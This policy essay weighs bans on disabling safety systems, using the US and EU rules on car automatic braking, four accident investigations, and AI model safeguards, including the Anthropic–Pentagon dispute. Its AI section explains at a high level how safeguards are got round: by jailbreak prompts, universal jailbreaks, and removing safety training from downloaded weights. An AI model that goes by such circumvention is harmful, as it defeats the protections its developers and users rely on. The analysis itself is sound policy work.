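The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 also requires automatic braking. All new cars have had to brake automatically for obstacles such as other vehicles since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. But the regulation lets carmakers provide an off switch, which Standard 127 forbids. Drivers must go through a sequence of actions to switch the braking off, and can switch off only one system at a time. The braking comes back on the next time the car starts. The regulation also requires that drivers be able to override the system, which Standard 127 doesn't address.

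The technical details are in a United Nations rule, Regulation No. 152, which requires at least two deliberate actions to switch the braking off. Many of the companies that commented on the American standard wanted NHTSA to copy it. Honda's design for the Pilot is already much like the European one, because switching the braking off takes several steps and it comes back on automatically. To sell the same car new in America once the standard applied, Honda would have to remove the option to switch the braking off.

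Volkswagen supplied the only substantial figures in the dispute on how often drivers use such a switch. Its data covered more than 30,000 cars in Europe with automatic braking that met Regulation No. 152, and more than 12 million trips. Drivers switched the system off on fewer than 0.005% of trips, and only 0.2% of the cars had it switched off more than ten times.

That is about 60 cars and at most about 600 trips. Sixty cars with eleven deactivations each would make 660 deactivations, so either the percentages are rounded or some drivers used the switch more than once in a trip. Either way, a few dozen drivers seem to have done nearly all the disabling. The figures don't show whether these drivers had faulty sensors, drove on racetracks, or disliked the system.

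NHTSA was not persuaded. It said that roads and driving habits in the United States differ from those in Europe, and that the petitioners had no evidence that Americans would behave like Europeans. That's true, but the difference would have to be very large to matter. Suppose that automatic braking in every American car would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, which is a generous estimate. If Americans switched it off on 0.005% of trips, as Volkswagen's European customers did, and those trips were as dangerous as any others, one more person would die every ten years. If they switched it off 100 times as often, ten more people would die each year.

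Trips with automatic braking off may not be average trips, because someone who disables it to drive aggressively is more likely to need it. Volkswagen also has an interest in the result, and its figures describe a switch that is tedious to use and resets itself, so they are not evidence that a permanent switch would do equally little harm. But the carmakers asked for the European design, and NHTSA had no American figures to counter the European ones.

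The same figures also weaken the carmakers' case, because few drivers would lose much if a switch that hardly anyone uses were removed. The exception may be the small group who repeatedly switched the braking off, but neither side investigated whether they had good reasons.

### How often the brakes act without cause

Those reasons depend largely on false activations, for which the evidence is poor and comes mainly from complaints. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints that the cars had braked for no apparent reason. Six of the complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. NHTSA later expanded the investigation, which was separate from the inquiry into the Insight and the Passport, to about three million vehicles.

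The first figure amounts to one complaint for about every 6,000 cars. The true rate of false braking must be higher, since most people who experience it never write to a federal agency, but nobody can tell from complaints whether it is ten or a thousand times higher. Drivers may also report a correct stop as a false one because they never saw the cyclist the car braked for. The *Consumer Reports* figure doesn't help much either, because people can be dissatisfied with automatic braking for other reasons, such as its price or noisy warnings.

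Standard 127 limits false activations only in two track tests. In one, the car drives over a radar-reflecting steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. In both tests, the automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. At 0.25 g a car loses about 9 km/h every second, which is noticeable but much gentler than an emergency stop.

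eCFR lists the conditions for these tests: a dry, straight track at 0 to 40 °C, with no rain or fog, clean sensors and no bridges overhead. A car that braked hard for the shadow of a bridge once a month could pass both tests. By the rule of three, even 100 clean runs over a steel plate would rule out only failure rates above 3%, and only for steel plates. The standard sets no limit on how many false stops a car may make per million miles, although that is the number a legislator would need in order to decide whether drivers can do without a switch.

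In November 2026, two and a half years after it forbade the off switch, NHTSA asked the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. Such data could be used to estimate B, the loss when a driver can't prevent the system's mistake. The agency had not measured this loss, though it may well have been right to think it small, since most drivers can still accelerate out of a false stop.

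### Lawsuit and delay

The request for data came with a proposal to postpone the standard, after two years of dispute. The president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, had called NHTSA's November 2024 reply to the petitions "a disastrous decision" that would endlessly frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive. On 17 January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) petitioned a federal appeals court to review the standard. Three days later the Trump administration took office and told agencies to reconsider recent rules. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold at the end of February 2025 at the government's request, and that it was still on hold in April 2026.

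On 24 November 2026, NHTSA formally proposed to give large carmakers until September 2031, and small ones until September 2032, to comply with the rule. Its early tests of 2025 models had found that cars still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

In 2024 the agency had been more confident. Of six cars tested from the 2023 model year, one had passed each required test with a vehicle ahead at least once, and it cost less than the average new car. In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, the share of models that avoided hitting a stationary car at 70 km/h on every run had risen from 10% to 56% within a year.

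Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and the industry had more than five years to prepare. It also calls the delay hard to reconcile with the department's efforts to speed up the introduction of self-driving cars, which depend on the same kind of braking. The 90% figure is weak evidence that the delay is unnecessary, because most of those systems were not designed to pass the new tests. The comparison with self-driving cars is a stronger argument, though a company that runs a few thousand expensive robotaxis can afford sensors that would be hard to put into every family car.

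The agency doesn't mention the ban on off switches in its announcement. The proposal would postpone that ban too, because it is part of the same standard, even though leaving out a switch requires no technical progress. There is a reasonable case for keeping the ban and the technical requirements together, since the case for denying drivers a switch depends on the system working well, and NHTSA now says that many systems don't yet work as well as it wants. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. Unless the agency adopts the change, the deadline for most carmakers is still 1 September 2029.

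## Four accidents that point in different directions

NHTSA forbade the off switch with little evidence about what happens when drivers use one. Accident investigators study only a handful of cases, but they can often establish who switched off what, why, and when, to the second. People had disabled safety systems at Chernobyl and in Tempe, and a flight crew overrode one in the collision over Überlingen. In the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the system created the danger. Only the driving software of the Uber car in Tempe was AI in today's sense, and the other systems were conventional automation.

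### Chernobyl, 1986

The most important safety system on the reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an emergency shutdown that lowered rods into the core to absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. Several devices triggered it automatically when something went wrong, and another system could supply emergency cooling water.

On the night of 25 April 1986 the staff were preparing to test a further safety measure. They wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps for a while after a blackout. They could disable protections by connecting wires between terminals, and the plant's procedures allowed this in some circumstances. The best-known account of what they did is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, usually called INSAG-7. It revises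 what the group wrote in 1986 about three protections that the staff had supposedly disabled:

- The staff blocked the emergency cooling about 11 hours before the accident, with the chief engineer's permission. The group believes that this made no difference to what followed.
- They also blocked the automatic shutdown that occurs when both turbines stop, as the procedures required at low power. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the only likely effect was to delay the accident by 39 seconds.
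- They failed to reset the device that shuts the reactor down when water in the steam drums runs low, but it kept working at a lower water level.

The dangerous decision was to raise nearly all the rods out of the core. The staff had planned the test for 700 megawatts of heat, but output fell to 30, for reasons nobody has established, and even with the rods raised they could bring it back only to 200. Plant rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to stay in, but the operators thought this limit only helped them spread the power evenly. They probably didn't know the current value either, because a computer some 50 metres from the controls took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. No automatic system enforced the limit.

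With so few rods in the core, the reactor was unstable. Boiling water cooled it, and water also absorbs neutrons, so when more of the water turned to steam, the chain reaction sped up and produced still more steam. The shutdown system probably made matters worse. A length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the power there rose before it could fall. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully, and the reactor exploded within seconds after the staff triggered the shutdown.

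*Chernobyl Accident 1986*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts 30 early deaths among operators and firefighters. It also cites a United Nations committee that attributes some 5,000 thyroid cancers to the accident, 15 of them fatal. Other estimates are much higher. In 2005, a group of UN agencies projected that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people could eventually die from the accident.

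In 1986 most of the blame for Chernobyl fell on the staff. An IAEA analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* said the accident "certainly was human error". According to Nuclear Engineering International, many commentators described a poorly trained crew who had disabled every safety system they had. The revised report puts more weight on the design. Soviet engineers had discovered at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983 that a shutdown could briefly raise the power. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but made none.

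The advisory group still considered critical actions by the operators "most ill judged", above all their decision to change the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power. It also thought that disabling protections was treated too lightly, both by the staff and in the written procedures. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge that night, disputed even the revised account. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected the claim that the high flow of coolant had made the water boil right at the bottom of the core.

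The Soviet authorities then set an operating limit that forbids staff to bypass the emergency protection while the reactor is at power, and the bypass now takes two keys. They also banned steady operation below 700 megawatts, put a display of the rod margin in the control room, redesigned the rods, and added 24 fast-acting ones. The redesign probably did more for safety than the keys, because the protections the staff had bypassed would not have prevented the explosion.

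### Tempe, 2018

The Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, had two systems that could brake for a pedestrian. One was Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. The other was Uber's experimental software, which drove the car by itself on routes that Uber had mapped. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

Volvo's automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives two technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. The car's brakes also weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

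Uber had also limited how its own software could brake. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the driver took over. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber was worried about violent manoeuvres for no reason, the same problem Honda's customers complain about. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in the previous year and a half. In 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't attribute those 25 to sudden braking.

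On 18 March 2018, at about 10 p.m., a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, a vehicle again and a bicycle. With each new classification it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber hadn't programmed it to allow for people crossing the road outside a crossing, although Uber's drivers routinely encountered them. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the one-second delay began.

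When this delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from her. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked fully at once, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph instead of 39 mph, allowing a quarter of a second for the brakes to take hold.

She died at the scene. KPBS (2019) gives her name as Elaine Herzberg and her age as 49.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. While the car was moving, the driver spent about a third of the time looking down towards a phone that was streaming television. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It filmed its drivers but rarely looked at the recordings, even though the few checks it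 made had caught 18 of them using phones. Its self-driving division had no safety department. The NTSB said that Arizona's weak supervision and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, had contributed too. Only the driver faced charges, so the case partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking switched on, in 20 variations of how the pedestrian might have walked. The car avoided her in 17, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo has an interest in such a result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham, a British research centre, reached a similar conclusion using a real car and a moving dummy.

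After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority. From December 2018 both systems were active together, and Uber had removed the one-second delay. The technical problems that led Uber to disable the factory brakes were real, but engineers solved them within months once the company had to.

No ban followed. The NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies submit a safety assessment before they test on public roads, and asked Arizona to require an application that includes a plan for handling inattentive drivers. In 2021, NHTSA instead ordered companies to report crashes of automated cars, which helps investigators but doesn't stop anyone from switching off the factory-installed automatic braking.

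### Überlingen, 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 with freight and a Tupolev with 60 passengers were converging at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany. Both had working collision-avoidance systems, which gave the two crews opposite instructions, as intended. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, gives the sequence in seconds before the collision:

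| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | The system warns of traffic | The system warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The crew begin to descend; the system tells them to climb | The system tells the crew to descend |
| 34 | | The crew begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction and the crew confirm it | |
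| 22 | | The system tells the crew to descend faster |
| 8 | The system tells the crew to climb faster | |

The controller didn't know what the two systems had ordered. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the instruction, but the message didn't reach him. He was alone, working two desks on different radio frequencies while a colleague rested. Technicians had switched his radar to a reduced mode that had no visual collision warning. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone, but couldn't get through.

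On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out the system's instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot questioned this, but nobody pursued it. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The investigators named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the system's instruction. They also blamed the company that ran Swiss air traffic control, which had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years. Finally, they blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against the system's instructions, but the investigators also found wording that gave air traffic control the highest priority.

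After the collision, DW reported that European officials thought international rules obliged pilots to follow the system, while Russian officials expected pilots to consider the instructions from both the system and the controller and then decide. The pilot Albright (2012), in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, thinks it unfair to blame the crew, because the international regulations did not cover such a conflict. A similar conflict had already occurred in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted the system. The pilots avoided each other only by sight.

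The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet when the aircraft collided. If the Boeing's crew had ignored their system and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well below them. It would be absurd to blame them for obeying, but the collision shows how dangerous it is when only one crew complies. The controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if both crews had relied on him. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' conclusion that the system's design allows only one procedure after the system issues an instruction, which is to follow it.

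In October 2002 the investigators recommended making this a duty, even when a controller says otherwise. International rules now do so, with the same exception for danger to the aircraft as the British rule. For example, a warning from another device that the aircraft is about to hit the ground takes priority. In 2004 the investigators recommended that even then a pilot should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, so a pilot who can't safely climb may stay level but shouldn't dive. This exception is much narrower than the general emergency exceptions in nuclear and aviation law.

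The designers expect crews to obey, but they also made the software better at reversing its instructions when one crew isn't following them. The newer version has been compulsory in European airspace since December 2015.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. These engines tend to push the nose up when the aircraft already meets the air at a steep angle, which can lead to a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like the older models. If a sensor on the side of the nose indicated too steep an angle while the flaps were in and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail for up to about nine seconds to bring the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with the electric trim switches on their control columns, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

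Boeing regarded MCAS as a handling aid, but it also counts as a safety system in the broad sense used here. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and didn't compare their readings.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off with a sensor that a workshop had miscalibrated by about 21 degrees. The plane's nose kept going down. The crew turned off the powered trim with two cut-off switches, moved the tail by hand for the rest of the flight, and landed safely. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit and helped.

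The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft. They countered MCAS more than 20 times but didn't use the cut-off switches. Boeing hadn't mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so the crew didn't know what they were countering. When the captain handed over to the first officer, the corrections became shorter and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Boeing and the FAA then reminded all crews of the cut-off switches. On 10 March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight used them, about half a minute after MCAS first acted on a false reading. It didn't save them, for several reasons that built on one another:

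- MCAS had already moved the tail far towards nose-down, and the crew had only partly corrected this when they cut the power.
- The switches disabled MCAS and the pilots' electric trim together. On older 737s, one of the two switches had stopped only the automatic commands and left the pilots their own.
- The crew now had to move the tail with a hand wheel connected to cables. The engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was flying faster than its permitted maximum, so the force of the air on the tail made the wheel extremely hard to turn. The first officer tried and said it wasn't working.
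- About two and a half minutes later, the flight recorder shows the electric trim working again, so the crew had presumably switched the power back on. They raised the nose slightly with two short inputs. Five seconds after the last one, MCAS pushed it down again, and they never recovered.

The first crash killed 189 people and the second 157.

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in their 2019 final report, including reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, information missing from the manuals, and maintenance mistakes. The Ethiopian report of 2022 gave MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause. The NTSB, which took part because Boeing is American, agreed about MCAS but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce engine power.

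Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The FAA required changes to the software before allowing the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle gets too steep, and it can't move the tail further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. Pilots also have to practise in a simulator.

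Even after 346 deaths, the two regulators, both careful, differed on one point, which was whether pilots should disable a warning they know to be false. A false sensor reading can also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that rattles the control column and is hard to ignore. The European regulator explicitly allowed crews to silence a false one by pulling a circuit breaker, while the FAA did not.

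### What made the difference

| | Chernobyl | Tempe | Überlingen | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of sensing | Poor: no quick reading of the rod margin | Mixed: Uber's software saw the pedestrian but couldn't classify her; Volvo's system probably would have | Good: no sign of a malfunction | Poor: one false sensor, with no comparison |
| Time to decide | Hours to abandon the test, seconds at the end | Months for the company, two to four seconds for an attentive driver | About 35 seconds | A few minutes, with several alarms at once |
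| Safe stop | Yes, until the staff had withdrawn the rods | Yes, by braking | No | No |
| What the operator knew | Not that a shutdown could raise the power | The company knew the factory brakes were off; the driver wasn't watching the road | That two instructions conflicted, but not that the other aircraft was descending | The first crew had not heard of MCAS; the second knew the procedure but probably not its limits |
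| Would a ban have helped? | Hardly, if it covered only the disabled protections | Probably, if it bound the company | Yes, if it covered overriding | No, it would have been harmful |

Überlingen and the 737 MAX are the most instructive pair because both crews had little time and couldn't stop, yet the best rule for one would have been fatal in the other. The main difference was whether the system or the crew had better information. At Überlingen, each aircraft's collision-avoidance system measured the other's position correctly, and the two systems coordinated their orders. The Tupolev's crew were looking for lights in the dark, and the controller told them that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. On the 737 MAX, the pilots could see from their other instruments that the nose was not too high, while MCAS relied on one sensor that was giving a false reading.

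A legislator would have had trouble telling the two systems apart in advance, because regulators had approved both. A ban on overriding "certified safety systems", passed in 2017, would have covered MCAS. The law should therefore make a system binding only after simple technical checks, such as how many independent sensors it uses and what it does when they disagree, both of which MCAS would have failed.

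The Ethiopian flight also complicates the case for letting a person overrule the system. The crew had the right to disable it, knew which switches to use, and used them quickly. But the switches also disabled the tool they needed to undo what the system had done. A right to disable a safety system is of little use if the operator can't control the machine afterwards. A law that guarantees the right should therefore also require manufacturers to test what happens once the system is off, including at high speed and with a frightened crew.

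At Chernobyl, the shutdown itself failed in this way. An off switch like the one the Etzionis want would not have protected anyone, because the staff had brought the reactor to a state where pressing the button was dangerous. An automatic system that stopped the reactor as soon as too few rods remained in the core would probably have ended the test hours earlier, while a shutdown still worked. A rule already forbade running with so few rods, but the staff didn't understand its purpose and could hardly tell when they were breaking it.

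The Tempe crash is the best support for a ban on disabling safety systems. The people who switched off the car's factory braking system had months to think and weren't responding to an emergency. Uber could have kept the test car off the road until that system and its own software worked together. A ban would have forced the company to solve the problem before the crash instead of after it. But the ban would have had to apply to Uber, because the safety driver had no say in the decision. It would also have had to cover Uber's own software, which the company weakened with a one-second delay without switching anything off.

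### The accidents nobody hears about

Four famous accidents are a poor basis for a law. Investigators examine flights that crash, but rarely flights on which the crew switches off a faulty system and lands safely. Suppose that crews disable a certain system on 10,000 flights, preventing 20 crashes that the system would have caused but causing two others. Anyone who read only the accident reports would find two crashes with the system off and conclude that crews should leave it on.

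For example, we know how the first Lion Air crew saved their aircraft mainly because it crashed the next day. Their captain reported some of the faults to the maintenance staff but didn't mention the cut-off switches, so the next crew never learned what had worked.

Looking only at accidents also makes safety systems seem less useful than they are. The public seldom hears about it when a collision-avoidance system separates two airliners, or when a car brakes for a child the driver hasn't seen. No one counts the operators who wanted to disable a system, couldn't, and were better off for it. Accident reports can show how a safety system or an override fails, but not how often.

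Hindsight also makes the remedies look more certain than they are. Volvo could simulate its brakes in Tempe because it knew the pedestrian's path, but nobody simulated the thousands of uneventful miles on which two systems with interfering radars might have braked unnecessarily.

Reports from operators can fill part of the gap. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and controllers. The FAA generally doesn't punish a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. But this protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, and switching off a safety system is nearly always deliberate. A ban would therefore give operators a reason not to report the cases that could show the ban is mistaken, unless the law also protected those who promptly report breaking it.

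## Can the rule be applied to today's AI models?

An AI model's safeguards are harder to specify in a law than automatic braking is, because some are inside the model, some are separate programs around it, and some are only contract clauses.

### What there is to remove, and who can remove it

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes all three kinds of safeguard for Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, so the model itself refuses some requests. Other programs monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain purposes.

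Which safeguards a person can remove depends largely on whether they have the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers.

| Who | What they can remove | What restrains them now |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything: it can train a version that refuses less, switch off its monitoring and rewrite its policy | Its public promises, its customers, and a few laws on the largest developers |
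| A business customer | Filters that the developer lets customers adjust, and any safeguards the customer added itself | Its contract; the EU's AI Act will add duties for most high-risk uses from December 2027 |
| A government customer | Whatever the developer agrees to leave out | Its contract, and the laws on what the government may do |
| Anyone with downloaded weights | The effects of the safety training; the developer's separate filters don't come with the weights | Licence terms and ordinary criminal law |

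Users can also get around safeguards without removing them, by writing a prompt, known as a jailbreak, that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. A jailbreak that works for one question resembles an override, but a universal jailbreak, which works for nearly any question, has much the same effect as disabling the safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said in December 2025 that testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they had tried, though the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. A ban that applied only to companies would not cover members of the public who write jailbreaks.

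### Duties that already exist

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to leave safeguards on. Organisations that use high-risk AI must take measures to ensure they follow the developer's instructions for use. If a bank's credit-rating system comes with an instruction to keep a certain check running, the bank breaks the law by switching that check off. The bank must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that following the instructions creates a risk, for example because the check is faulty, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the authorities. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

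The duty has large gaps. It won't apply to most high-risk systems until December 2027, it doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot, and the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the developer's instructions don't mention the filters, the customer may also be free to remove them.

The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, and someone who modifies such a model can become subject to them. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Undoing a model's safety training takes far less, so a person who does this to a downloaded model would normally stay below the threshold.

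China protects a narrower safeguard, the labels that identify text, images and sound as AI-generated. Since September 2025, no individual or company may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or provide tools or services for doing so. As an exception, a provider may supply content without a visible label to a user who asks for it, if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps records for at least six months.

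California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, makes developers supervise their customers. Companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users must build hidden markings into the images, video and sound their systems generate. If they license a system, the contract must require the licensee to keep this capability. A company that learns a licensee has removed the capability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A later law moved the start date to August 2026.

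Revoking a licence works well when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can close the account. If the licensee has a copy of the weights, the model keeps working after the licence is revoked, and only a court can stop its use. Labels are also easier to police than filters. Anyone with the right tool can check an image for a marking, but an outsider who sees a harmless answer can't tell whether a filter was on.

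### Bills in Congress

The best-known proposals in the US Congress in 2026 took other approaches. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Like the British amendment on data centres, the bill would in effect forbid companies to remove a required shutdown switch, but its purpose is to ensure that models can be shut down.

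Senate negotiators worked on a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A court might find that a company breaches such a duty when it removes a dangerous model's filters, but courts would have to decide this case by case.

The draft would also override state AI laws. A House draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would do the same for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the wording, either draft could suspend California's licensing duty without replacing it with a federal one. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive, with President Trump still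 opposed to regulation.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Congress debated, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Claude's developer give up some of its safeguards. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the military had its own version, Claude Gov, with a more permissive usage policy. By January 2026 this policy allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

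These two prohibitions were purely contractual, as the district court found. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. The company also doesn't see the military's prompts and can't alter or shut down a model the military is already running. So the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to delete the two prohibitions from the contract and didn't need it to disable a program.

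In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause for every AI contract the department signs. The Pentagon's main reason was that the law and the military's elected leaders should decide what the military does, and that no supplier should hold a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael also had a practical worry, that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in one operation, although the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

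Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, the company thought that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

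On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

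Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and the results conflict. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute Hegseth relied on in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The court found no sign of such an adversary, and noted that Michael had written to Amodei "I think we are very close here" the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk.

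The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority was willing to assume Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions for ever.

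Both findings about control can be true, because Anthropic can't stop Claude in the middle of a battle but does influence what next year's model will refuse. The Pentagon has some protection against that influence, because it tests each new model before approving it and can keep the old one for a while.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was about deception and sabotage, and did not cover a contractor who openly enforces limits that the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's successor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

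On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. For now the designation under the 2018 law stands. The Pentagon has alternatives. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had reportedly agreed by May to use models from eight other companies in classified systems.

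Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The district court accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose a supplier that does not restrict these uses.

### Law, contract or developer?

A developer could limit what a government does with a model by training the model to refuse certain work. The model would refuse even on a secret network that the developer can't see. But a model that receives a million phone records often can't tell whether the user is looking for a terrorist or mapping a protest movement. Training refusals could also be legally risky for the developer. If "manipulating" a product requires no bad motive, a model that Anthropic has trained to refuse an order might count as a supply-chain risk just as much as a contract that forbids the order.

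A contract is more precise, and the parties can adapt it to a particular model, but it is hard to enforce. After Anthropic's talks collapsed, its competitor OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that OpenAI said it could terminate the agreement if the government broke it. A supplier that can't see the prompts might learn of a breach only from a journalist. If it then ended the contract, it would lose the revenue, and the government could turn to a competitor with looser terms.

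People on opposite sides of the dispute agree that a company shouldn't make the final decision. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, objects to "a private veto over lawful operations" and wants officials accountable to the public to decide. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), groups critical of Hegseth say Americans shouldn't have to rely on a private company to defend their constitutional rights, because "That is Congress's job."

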